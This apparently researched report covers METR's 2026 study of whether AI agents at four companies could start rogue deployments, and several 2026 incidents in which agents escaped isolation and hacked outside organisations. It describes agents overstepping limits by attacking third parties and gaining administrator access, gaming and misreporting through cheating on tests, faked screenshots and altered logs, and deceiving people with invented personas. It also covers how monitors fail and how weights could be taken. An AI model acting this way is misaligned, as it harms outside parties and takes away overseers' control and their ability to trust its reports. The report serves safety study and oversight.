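METR called the exercise a pilot. It covered the four weeks from 16 February to 16 March. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including the raw reasoning they wrote out. The companies also provided non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast progress was going. METR wrote a private report for each company and agreed with it which confidential details could appear in public. METR then wrote the public report. (Companies could redact details about themselves or drop out unannounced.)

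Studying whole companies allowed METR to consider how much freedom the agents had. Wiblin (2026), in *Landmark new METR report*, a video for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, points out that tests of a model alone miss this because an agent's opportunities depend on the company's security. According to *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, a post calling on Congress to require such assessments, the agents often had permissions comparable to those of human employees. METR knew of no company with strict requirements for human oversight of the agents. Google reported that staff used AI assistance in almost all work that involved writing code, and Anthropic reported that AI wrote a large percentage of its code.

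METR got much of its inside information from a questionnaire, which limited what it could learn. Cotra (2026), in *Total research transparency would be nice*, explains that each question needed an obvious connection to misalignment risk. METR could ask whether a model reasoned in a form that people can't read, but it couldn't ask a company to describe its training process in detail. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers before METR received them.

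For months, only a small group at METR could discuss all the confidential material. Cotra, who led the project with Hjalmar Wijk, says many new considerations came up once the team could talk to more people. METR was therefore well placed to check for dangers it already had in mind, but could easily have missed others.

### Means: what the agents could do

METR tested agents on six benchmarks, four of them its own, and eight open-ended challenge tasks. The challenges ranged from hacking METR's own infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight. METR found that agents did best on tasks where they could easily check their progress, such as rewriting existing software, finding security flaws or making code run faster. They completed projects of this kind that would take human experts days or weeks.

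One of the benchmarks was MirrorCode, which METR developed with the research organisation Epoch AI. An agent has to recreate a complex program in a different programming language without seeing the original code. Agents completed some MirrorCode tasks that would take people weeks. Wiblin reports that the most capable models also completed almost all of METR's software engineering tasks, including some that would take a professional 10 or 20 hours.

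The agents were much weaker at strategy, stealth and anticipating what an opponent would notice and do. METR saw a similar weakness wherever "hill-climbing" was difficult or risky. An agent hill-climbs when it makes many small attempts, quickly finds out whether each one worked, and builds on the successes. This is a good way to speed up a slow program but a poor way to hide from a security team, because the first bad attempt may give the agent away.

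METR researcher David Rein tested this weakness while working inside Anthropic for three weeks. Rein wrote 16 strategies that would work against Anthropic's monitoring and 16 that would not, to see whether models could tell them apart. The company's best internal models scored near chance. With only 32 strategies, the test could miss a modest ability to distinguish them. If a model judged each strategy separately, it would get 11 to 21 right about 95% of the time by guessing, and a model with a true accuracy of 60% would usually score in that range too. Still, the result is good evidence that the models could not reliably recognise a sound plan, let alone come up with one.

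Agents also made obvious mistakes when they tried to avoid detection. They disguised suspicious commands in ways that made the commands stand out more, or attracted a monitor's attention by checking whether their sabotage had worked.

An escaped copy would also need an income, and Claude Opus 4.7 failed to earn one in an experiment Wiblin describes. It had $5,000, four days of internet access and instructions to make as much money as possible, but it made nothing across four runs. The $5,000 would have paid for roughly four to six weeks' rental of the two GPUs that ran the larger Qwen model in the Palisade experiments. Running a frontier model would use up the money much faster. Four short runs don't prove that an agent would never find a source of income, and a model willing to steal would have other options. Still, the experiment supports Anthropic's view that an escaped copy of a model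 from that period might soon run out of funds.

### Motive: the 44 incidents

METR judged the agents' motives mainly from how they behaved in real use and on difficult tests, and from the incentives that training gave them. It put little weight on benchmarks that measure a model's inclinations or on staged demonstrations of misalignment. This approach discounts much of the published evidence that a model might try to copy its own weights, which comes mostly from experiments that researchers set up to provoke an attempt.

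METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which an agent took steps that were clearly against its user's intentions. They came from four kinds of source:

| Source | Incidents |
|---|---|
| METR's ability tests on the models companies shared | 18 |
| Anthropic's system cards | 21 (13 for Mythos Preview, 7 for Opus 4.7, 1 for Opus 4.6) |
| An OpenAI blog post | 3 |
| Companies in the pilot, anonymously | 2 |

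METR scored each incident for overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task) and for deception (what it did to avoid detection or hide its actions). It found elements of both in 25 incidents. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. But no agent took effective steps to disable a monitor or erase evidence from the logs, so routine monitoring could have caught all of these incidents if the companies had applied it.

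Some of the cases look like ordinary cheating. One agent made a fake screenshot of a web app and presented it as proof that the work was done. Another accidentally saw the correct answer to a problem, then made its own answer less precise so that it wouldn't look suspicious. An analysis of that model's internal activity found patterns associated with avoiding suspicion, which makes it less likely that the imprecision was an innocent mistake.

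Wiblin considers a different case the most relevant to rogue deployments. Claude Opus 4.6 had instructions to use a particular OpenAI model, but the account it was given had run out of credit. Opus noted that the task called for that model and that the scoring covered only the final output. It then used a free AI model it found online. The violation was small, but the agent had obtained outside computing resources because its permitted ones had run out.

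The total of 44 is weak evidence of how often agents misbehave, because METR found more than 100 cheating solutions in its own tests and included only those that seemed most interesting after a quick review. Most of the public cases come from Anthropic, but that may only be because Anthropic's system cards are more detailed. METR also could not rule out much more severe incidents that companies had missed or not disclosed.

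The severity scores are approximate too. METR sorted the incidents into four tiers, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent, and had Claude Opus 4.7 score them within each tier. Claude Opus 4.7 was itself the agent in at least seven of the incidents it scored.

METR's figures on cheating give a better idea of frequency. On its hardest evaluation tasks, the agent cheated in at least 16% of the runs that appeared to succeed. On one programming task, Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts once the task was hard enough. The second figure is higher partly because it covers a single task and includes attempts that failed.

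Companies report much lower rates in their system cards. Wiblin says this is because cheating becomes this common only when tasks are very difficult or impossible. For example, OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 lied about completing an impossible programming task in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for the model before it. A model's behaviour on routine work therefore doesn't reliably predict what it will do when it gets stuck.

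METR concluded that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or to appear to have finished. But it knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios. It found a more short-term motive, since agents usually work with limited computing power and extra resources can help them complete a task. Training can also reinforce cheating, because a model that fools the grader gets the same reward as one that solves the problem.

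An agent that only wants to finish a task would have enough motive to start a small rogue deployment. It would have less reason to keep one hidden for months, because it has no obvious use for the deployment once the task is done.

METR had less evidence about why particular models behaved as they did. In July it called for outside researchers to get the access needed to find out, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Researchers would be able to rerun the models in similar situations, search the training data for similar incidents and, ideally, remove parts of that data to see whether the behaviour changed.

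### Opportunity: whether anyone would stop them

METR found that the most advanced models needed to reason in words to do hard tasks, so monitoring that reasoning was likely to work. Cotra reports that all four companies said they did not use architectures that let a model think at length in a form people can't read. They also said they had not intentionally trained their models' reasoning to look legible. Such training could produce tidy explanations that no longer reflected what the model was doing.

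METR supplemented these statements by measuring how well models performed on four benchmarks without written reasoning and by running experiments on how misleading written reasoning could be.

The companies' monitoring systems caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but METR found that they varied in quality and could be disabled or fooled. Rein found weaknesses in Anthropic's monitors, but the models were very bad at exploiting them, even with Rein's help. Anthropic fixed problems as Rein found them.

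According to Wiblin's summary, Rein thought Anthropic's monitoring would not reliably catch any single rogue action by a deeply misaligned Claude. But the model would need to take many actions to achieve anything meaningful, and Rein expected the company to catch it within a few days, or weeks at most. He thought staff could then find and reverse most of what it had done.

METR had more direct evidence about opportunity at Anthropic than at the other three companies. An Anthropic employee had arranged Rein's exercise separately from the pilot, and the other companies had no equivalent, so METR relied more on what they told it about their monitoring. The weaknesses Rein found don't show that Anthropic was less secure than the others, because it was the first to let an outsider look for them in this way.

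A longer-term problem is that companies mostly use their own models to monitor their own agents, and a misaligned model might not report another copy of itself. A company can test for this by checking whether the monitor flags staged examples of bad behaviour. Wiblin says companies were not yet doing this at scale because they mostly didn't think collusion was a concern.

### What the conclusion covers

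METR distinguished small deployments from robust ones, and considered a minimal deployment plausible at all four companies. As Wiblin describes the report, this meant that agents could take about as much computing power as the employee they worked for had access to, set up machines on it to run more agents, and hide this from casual oversight.

Robustness is a rogue deployment's ability to survive once the company starts looking for it. METR concluded that agents could not hide a rogue deployment of significant scale from an active investigation, or keep one running against a high-priority effort to shut it down. A large deployment would leave traces in cloud logs, billing records and network monitoring. The agents would have to keep all of these consistent with each other, and one mistake could expose them.

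METR used the word "plausibly" to describe what agents might have been able to do. It did not report that any had done it, though the most severe of the 44 incidents approached what it would take to set up a minimal rogue deployment. Wiblin's reference to models pursuing "their own independent goals" goes further than METR's evidence, most of which was about models trying too hard to complete goals that people had given them.

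METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, so readers can't tell from its conclusion which of them had the best protection.

METR attributed the lack of robustness to the agents' limited abilities. It didn't claim that agents would never want a lasting deployment, or that the companies' safeguards could stop a more capable agent. Its reassurance therefore depends on agents remaining poor at strategy and stealth. AI companies have reason to improve both, and they are trying hard to improve strategic planning, which would make agents more useful for ordinary work.

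### From a hidden deployment to escaped weights

An agent could start a rogue deployment without moving any weights, by sending requests to a model the company already runs or by starting more agents on machines its user can access. METR's executive summary gives one conclusion about rogue deployments and does not separately estimate the chance that weights leave a company.

Taking the weights would mean getting past further controls. According to Wiblin, Anthropic and OpenAI both required two people to approve access to them as of May 2026, so an agent using one employee's permissions would have had to persuade or deceive someone else. Google DeepMind planned a similar rule, though Wiblin was unsure whether it was in place, and he knew of no such protection at Meta. This is Wiblin's account, not a METR finding. If it is right, an agent at Anthropic or OpenAI might have been able to start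 a small rogue deployment but not reach the weights.

A hidden deployment could still help an agent escape later by giving it time and computing power to prepare under less monitoring. METR's evidence suggests that agents in early 2026 would have used that opportunity poorly. They would have needed to study the company's defences and choose a good plan, but the best Anthropic models could barely tell good plans from bad ones.

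METR's finding on robustness is less reassuring about weights that have already left the company. Agents' poor planning makes an escape less likely to succeed, but if one does succeed, the company can't shut down a copy on someone else's server.

Rein's estimate that Anthropic would catch a rogue model within days or weeks also applies better to a secret deployment than to theft of the weights. Suppose, for illustration, that monitors have a 1% chance of catching each rogue action. They would catch an agent that took 200 actions about 87% of the time (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰), but one that took five about 5% of the time. Running a secret deployment takes many actions, while copying the weights may take only a few if the agent already has access to them. Approval rules and limits on outgoing traffic therefore matter more for protecting the weights.

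### The forecast and the planned repeat

METR expected the plausible robustness of rogue deployments to increase substantially in the months after its assessment, because AI capabilities were advancing rapidly. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* reports METR's warning that agents' means, motive and opportunity could all increase significantly.

No later assessment has tested this forecast directly. At the doubling time of 3.6 months that Kinniment and colleagues measured in November, time horizons would have grown about fivefold between mid-March and early December. But that rate comes largely from software tasks, where agents were already strong in March. METR thought poor judgement and poor stealth held agents back, and in its November tests they were still weak at open-ended research that needs judgement.

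Astra's results in OpenAI's sabotage tests suggest that stealth has improved, at least against monitors that read only a model's written reasoning. METR was probably right that robustness would increase, but nobody has published a measurement of the increase across all four companies.

METR tentatively planned to run a similar process in late 2026. Wiblin (2026) says METR could use the method every six months, which would have put the next assessment in August or September. As of 5 December, METR had not published a second industry-wide report or announced that it had started work on one.

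METR carried out another major assessment after the pilot, from August to October 2026. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists both exercises. In the later one, METR examined how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research and did not reassess rogue deployments at the four companies.

A repeat of the pilot could be under way in private. The pilot was published about three months after its assessment window opened. On the same schedule, a repeat that started in December 2026 would come out around March 2027, a year after the pilot's window closed. If the recent trend continued, time horizons would have grown about tenfold by then.

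## Were the AI agent break-ins of 2026 cases of self-exfiltration?

The public evidence doesn't show that the break-ins were self-exfiltration. In 2026, agents built on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta got into outside organisations' computers during tests, but no developer has reported that an agent copied a model's weights or ran a copy of itself elsewhere. The agents did complete other steps an escape would need. Some broke out of isolation, others used credentials that weren't theirs, and a few altered records of their actions. OpenAI's incident is the most informative because its agents also took over part of OpenAI's own network.

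### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The incident began during ordinary training. On 8 May, an agent had to fill in a spreadsheet using online files it could not reach. OpenAI had not meant to set an impossible task. The agent kept trying, and attempted without success to get onto the internet through an internal service that supplied software packages. Four days later, another agent left a note on the same service asking for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and by 26 May agents were reaching the internet, according to OpenAI's technical report.

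OpenAI staff noticed parts of this. In late May, one team saw an agent using the message board. On 27 June, a security alert led responders to a hacking evaluation whose agents were using the board, but the on-call staff advised that the run could continue. In early July, the agents overloaded the service, and it went down. Investigators found that someone had taken administrator-level control of it, so OpenAI revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the known routes. It resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July.

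The evaluation was ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model must exploit a software flaw and retrieve a hidden string, the flag, as proof. On 8 July the agents found a new way to leave each other messages. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, where they ran code on dozens of servers and downloaded four private code repositories. The Decoder reported that Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. An internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of this, with some help from GPT-5.6 Sol.

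OpenAI did not know that its agents were attacking anyone, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and had already contacted the FBI by the time OpenAI realized its agents were responsible. The alert that exposed the agents came on 19 July, 68 days after the first note. In that time, people at OpenAI had investigated the agents' activity more than once without recognizing the attacks.

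### METR's six days on site

OpenAI invited METR to investigate in late July. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six because the company twice asked them back to look at more data. They had more than 70,000 messages and files from the board and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning. METR took no payment but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

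METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 joined the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% quickly took part. They generally recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical. A few refused, and OpenAI reports that some took destructive action to stop a transfer of private data.

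The agents had already worked out how to produce the flag for any of their tasks, but they believed that the scorer would also check whether they had obtained it in the intended way. OpenAI's version of the benchmark had no such check, so they could simply have submitted the flags. METR found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and only secondarily to find solutions. According to The Decoder, Hugging Face's forensic analysis identified the goal as stealing test solutions. METR's account is better evidence because the investigators could read the agents' reasoning.

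The same belief led agents to tamper with their records. At least 20% of those in METR's dataset showed clear interest in doing so, and about 7% altered part of their action logs. In every case METR saw, the aim was to fool the automated scorer rather than people, but the altered logs would also have misled anyone who relied on them. METR saw only small-scale tests and could not rule out better-hidden ones, partly because it had to rely on AI for much of the reading. It used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, for some of this work.

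OpenAI set the investigation period at 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all of METR's evidence dates from 7 July or later. The investigation did not cover the events during training in May, the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the damage, or whether the agents would have done something worse if they'd had reason to.

The period METR examined is a serious limitation for anyone interested in self-exfiltration, because it ended before the agents turned back to OpenAI's own network between 13 and 19 July. There they gained full administrator access to a research cluster that supported the virtual machines agents work in. In Redwood's design, those machines correspond to the execution server, not the server that holds the weights. In its public summary, OpenAI doesn't say whether the cluster offered any route to the weights or whether anyone checked for missing copies. OpenAI did quarantine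 the research model's weights and tighten access to weights more generally, but a careful company would have done both even if it didn't suspect a theft.

### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. On 30 July, Anthropic reported three incidents among 141,006 evaluation runs, and it found a fourth in August. An outside partner had built all the evaluations. The prompts told Claude that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. None of the prompts specified which systems Claude was allowed to attack.

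| Model | What it did | How it interpreted its situation |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into third parties' systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic had not yet studied this in depth |
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Attacked a real company that shared its fictional target's name, took user data in bulk and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise |
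| Internal research model | Broke into unrelated third parties' accounts | Decided it was on a replica of the internet, then realised its mistake and stopped |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then got into a security company's database | Kept stating that it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence against this |

Mythos 5 came closest to looking for money. To publish the package it needed an email address, and to get the address it needed a phone number. It tried to use credentials for payment services and searched for cryptocurrency to pay for the number. When that failed, it found a free email provider. An escaped model would have to raise far more than the price of a phone number, and keep doing so. Still, Mythos 5 tried to raise money without being told to, because money would have removed an obstacle.

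Anthropic's wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that the scan flagged. This method suits the question of self-exfiltration fairly well, because a model that sent its weights to an outside server would normally leave an outside address in its transcript. In the four incidents, Anthropic found no attempt by Claude to hide evidence or coordinate with other agents, and no goal beyond the assigned task.

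In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude seemed to believe that its targets were simulated. It later concluded that it had trusted what the model wrote too much. When researchers reran the Mythos 5 transcript with stronger hints that the environment was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but was just as willing to attack. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other instances of Mythos 5 were much more likely to conclude that the same evidence came from a real system when they saw it without the preceding context. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, meaning that the model interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue. The internal model may have stopped by luck, since it continued in most reruns.

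### The UK institute's test of Mythos 5

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave its agents internet access to measure their capabilities. It ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times across seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of those runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs.

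A single Mythos 5 agent took most of the actions in one sustained effort. It submitted malicious code to an open-source project and invented people to press the maintainer to accept it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. Later agents found and used accounts and instructions that the agent had left behind. The 43 runs were therefore not fully independent, so the rate of 9 in 43 doesn't reliably show how often a fresh agent would behave this way.

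Some of the prompts wrongly suggested to the agents that the challenge couldn't be solved within the rules. That can't be the whole explanation, because agents in some other runs had everything they needed and still broke the rules. None of them tried to break out of the test environment or attack the institute's own systems.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident in a simulation to find out what would have made the model stop. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. With about four such edits, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked directly, that an attack would be harmful and out of scope, but even with 16 edits it attacked in every sample. When they added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

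Five other models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5, also frequently attacked in situations where they had stated that an attack would harm real people. This is a problem for any safety case that relies on asking a model what it would do. A model might say that copying its weights is unacceptable and then copy them halfway through a long task.

### How far the agents got

| Part of an escape | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Anthropic's four incidents | UK AISI's test |
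|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving the test environment | Yes, by defeating its isolation | Yes, through a connection left open by mistake | No breakout; the agents used internet access they had been given |
| Moving model weights | None reported | None reported | None reported |
| Running copies elsewhere | None reported, though agents ran code on outside machines | None reported | None reported |
| Gathering resources | Credentials, a foothold on another cloud platform, administrator access | Credentials; Mythos 5 also looked for money | Online accounts, which later agents reused |
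| Hiding | Some agents altered logs to fool the scorer | No attempts found | Fake identities, edited activity and an anonymity network |

Google and Meta had similar cases. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Gemini had hacked three. Both developers confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) groups the Meta case with the others as one where people had asked the model only to complete a cybersecurity test. Entering another company's systems is evidence about hacking ability and recklessness, but it doesn't bring a model closer to its own weights.

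Agents ran code on other people's machines in several of these incidents, but that code was not the model. The OpenAI agents used a hacked application on Modal, a cloud platform, as a base for further attacks while the model presumably kept running on OpenAI's hardware. When a large share of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, including those of every central coordinator METR had identified, the attack on Hugging Face slowed considerably. After the alert on 19 July, OpenAI could start shutting down the evaluation runs, which would not have stopped an escaped copy of the model.

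The message board preserved discoveries for agents that started later, and some agents set up automatic messages to report back after their own runs ended. UK AISI's agents inherited accounts in a similar way. A group of agents can therefore continue a project for days without any of them surviving or copying itself, as long as the developer keeps starting new ones.

The OpenAI incident looks more like an internal rogue deployment, in METR's sense, than an escape. The fit is imperfect because OpenAI had launched the agents itself and knew they were running. However, it didn't know they had organised themselves into a joint project.

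### Recklessness, warning or poor security?

Most of the evidence about motive suggests that the agents were trying too hard to finish a task. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. OpenAI later found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure in this evaluation could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. Agents also used administrator access to study how their test was scored, although a model with a settled wish to escape would have had better uses for it.

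But the agents' aims changed. Some stopped working on their own tasks and took risks that would probably make them fail, because the results might help the group. One agent hesitated over an unauthorised attack on Hugging Face, then went ahead after another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. METR found that 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that traced back to a single coordinator. Developers mostly test a model's inclinations one agent at a time, which would miss this kind of influence. If one agent in a thousand decided that copying the weights would help, other agents might join it.

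Cotra, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, calls the incident "a major warning shot" and thinks it might be the last one people get. OpenAI also calls it a warning shot. The agents got past OpenAI's isolation, then did so again by a different route after the company repaired the service. They used previously unknown flaws and gained control of a cluster inside their developer's network. An escaping model would need most of those skills to get near its weights.

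The slow response is at least as worrying. The agents set off alerts and crashed a service that other work depended on. Anthropic's February argument about self-exfiltration relied partly on a model failing visibly much more often than it succeeded. OpenAI's agents failed visibly for weeks but were able to carry on because the people who saw the signs either didn't understand them or didn't pass them on. Anyone making such an argument therefore has to show both that failures will be visible and that someone will act on them.

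The incidents provide much less evidence about the later steps. No agent is known to have tried to move a very large file out of a guarded network, find suitable chips or keep a copy running. The agents also worked without many of the safeguards that developers apply to released models.

Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos finds the break-ins less novel. McKerchar's *When AI doesn’t know the target is real* describes OpenAI's case as "more of a containment story than an attacker story" and argues that long-established security fundamentals still decide the outcome. The programmer Simon Willison wrote on his blog that he was most surprised that UK AISI had run its agents without any network sandboxing. Anthropic largely agrees about its own incidents. It believes they would not have happened if the evaluations had been isolated as intended.

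That explanation fits Anthropic and UK AISI better than it fits OpenAI, which had isolated its agents and tested the isolation. Better monitoring might still have stopped OpenAI's agents. The company was not running its monitors of written reasoning on these evaluations, and it estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. The estimate is plausible, but OpenAI made it with hindsight, and its staff had received earlier alerts without recognising what they meant.

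Poor security also doesn't explain why the models attacked when they had the chance. The replays of the UK incident show that Mythos 5 would attack under almost any description of its target. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* describes the run of incidents as evidence of a control problem. The disagreement over the cause matters more for predicting what models will do than for protecting weights. Limits on outgoing traffic work whatever the cause, and developers have to rely mainly on controls of that kind until they can correct the models' recklessness.

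### What the organisations changed

OpenAI now requires monitoring of written reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or evaluation. It is also isolating its sandboxes more strictly, and it is training models to stop when a task is impossible and to distrust instructions from agents with no authority to give them. For the most severe alerts, responders are expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

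Half an hour is much shorter than ten weeks, but it may still be too long to stop a model's weights from being copied out. At one gigabit per second, the larger Qwen model in the Palisade experiments (119 gigabytes) would transfer in about 16 minutes, and a one-terabyte model in a little over two hours. The 30-minute rule therefore offers much more protection if the network also limits how fast data can leave.

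Anthropic has added live monitors that can block an action, and they reliably caught the incidents when Anthropic tested them on the transcripts. Its new offline monitors, which review a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the monitor also accepted the model's claim that everything was simulated. Anthropic now tests new models for the behaviour seen in the incidents and has set security requirements for partners that run unreleased models without cyber safeguards. It also signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation, initially lasting eight weeks, with access to employees and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents.

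UK AISI now requires a justification for internet access in each evaluation, and it is introducing monitoring that can block an agent's actions as they happen. It is also sharing its transcripts with METR for an independent review.

Newer Claude models behave better but still take harmful actions. In Anthropic's simulation of its own incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Before doing so, they always correctly stated that the setting was simulated, so the rates may be different on real systems. The results for OpenAI's models conflict. Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's test with planted services, but took unsanctioned attack actions more often than Sol in UK AISI's September simulations.

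## Can outside evaluators act as a check on the developers?

Outside evaluators can tell the public when a developer's argument for safety is weak, and METR has done so more than once. But METR sees only what a company agrees to show it, the company can withhold some of that from readers, and METR can't make anyone act on its findings. Its terms with developers improved during 2026, but when METR studied Anthropic from the inside that autumn, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

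### How METR's terms changed

METR did its first tests of GPT-4 and Claude under confidentiality agreements, and later asked people not to describe the tests as audits. By October 2025, Anthropic had given METR drafts of its pilot sabotage report to review, both with and without redactions. In its March 2026 review of the report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR also discussed the redactions in the public version. An evaluator that sees both versions can tell readers whether the redactions hide a weakness, even if it can't reveal what was removed.

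Companies' power over METR's own publications has varied more:

| Engagement | What METR could draw on | What the company could do to the publication |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report, February to March 2026 | The best internal models and confidential information from four companies | Redact or anonymise its own non-public information, or leave the project unannounced |
| Test of GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | The model, its written reasoning and OpenAI's answers to questions | Approve or reject the text |
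| Review of Anthropic's section on misalignment, October 2026 | Anthropic's internal report | Veto the review or redact any part of it |
| Assessment of AI research at Anthropic, November 2026 | Internal data and interviews with staff | Redact non-public information, though METR could disclose that it had |

The October review had some of the strictest terms because Jurkovic and colleagues had agreed to do it before Anthropic changed its approach. They report that Anthropic made no redactions and that none of their conclusions changed during its review of the text. That is reassuring, but even an unused veto power can affect what reviewers write, because they know what might be vetoed.

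The companies in the early-2026 pilot had no right to approve the public report, which METR calls a meaningful improvement on its previous arrangements. They received a draft a week before publication. METR mentioned a company's redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it says that some interesting supporting details were removed without a note.

A company could also leave the pilot silently at any point before it approved the use of its confidential information. Four companies stayed, and readers can't tell whether any others started and left. Suppose one company in five would get a bad result and half of those would leave before publication. Only one in nine published results would then be bad (0.1 / 0.9). Letting companies leave silently was a reasonable concession in a pilot, when METR had to persuade them to try something new. If it became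 permanent, companies with the worst results could keep them out of the published evidence.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a METR team had begun receiving employee-like access. Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment, workspace and the use of internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026), a Japanese news report by 春夏冬, adds that their permissions are close to those of Anthropic's own risk-assessment team, and that Anthropic cannot veto the publication of their risk analysis. Anthropic can still end the access, but having announced it publicly, it could not do so as quietly as a participant could leave the pilot.

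Anthropic kept the right to require redactions. It argues that some safety-relevant information would help malicious actors and that some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. It wants evaluators to understand its systems nearly as well as it does and to share their evidence and conclusions with the public.

Companies also have a security reason to limit access, since every outside organisation that holds their secrets is another target for thieves. In August, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and had later probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. But an evaluator that had studied how a company guards its weights would have information useful to someone trying to steal them.

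### The November 2026 assessment

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best test so far of what the public gains from giving outside evaluators deep access. METR was studying how fast Anthropic's research was progressing, but a study of whether a model could reach its own weights would raise many of the same problems.

METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. But Lorica points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that METR still did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

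METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main published measurement combines scores on many benchmarks, and METR's best estimate from it was 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. These figures alone are consistent with the rate of progress having hardly changed or almost tripled.

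Readers can't see most of the other evidence that informed METR's judgement. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that redactions had been made and whether any findings depended significantly on the missing material. METR could also freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk. At the top of the report, it told readers that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". It also listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss, although some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

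The disclosure is useful because METR's statements about redactions differ between reports. Jurkovic and colleagues reported no redactions in October. For the pilot, METR said that no redacted information had been important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise. Readers can therefore tell that they have to take the November conclusions on trust more than those of the earlier reports.

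Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were uncertain how to read it. Readers therefore have to trust how METR weighed conflicting evidence they can't see, whereas with a single clear measurement they would only have to trust METR's confirmation that it existed. Cotra argues that outsiders should have to trust evaluators' honesty but not their judgement on hard scientific questions. METR's Hugging Face report did much better by that standard. Cotra says a careful reader's interpretation of it would be "about as good as mine".

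Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a serious reason, particularly for this subject, because a detailed account of what speeds up AI research could show competitors how to speed up their own. Those details are also worth a lot of money.

Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, wrote to Anthropic on 27 November to ask about the basis for the redactions. Pip White, Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, replied a week later that the information was commercially sensitive and could also accelerate other developers. White (2026) declined to give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess. Outsiders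 can't tell whether a given redaction protects the public or only the business.

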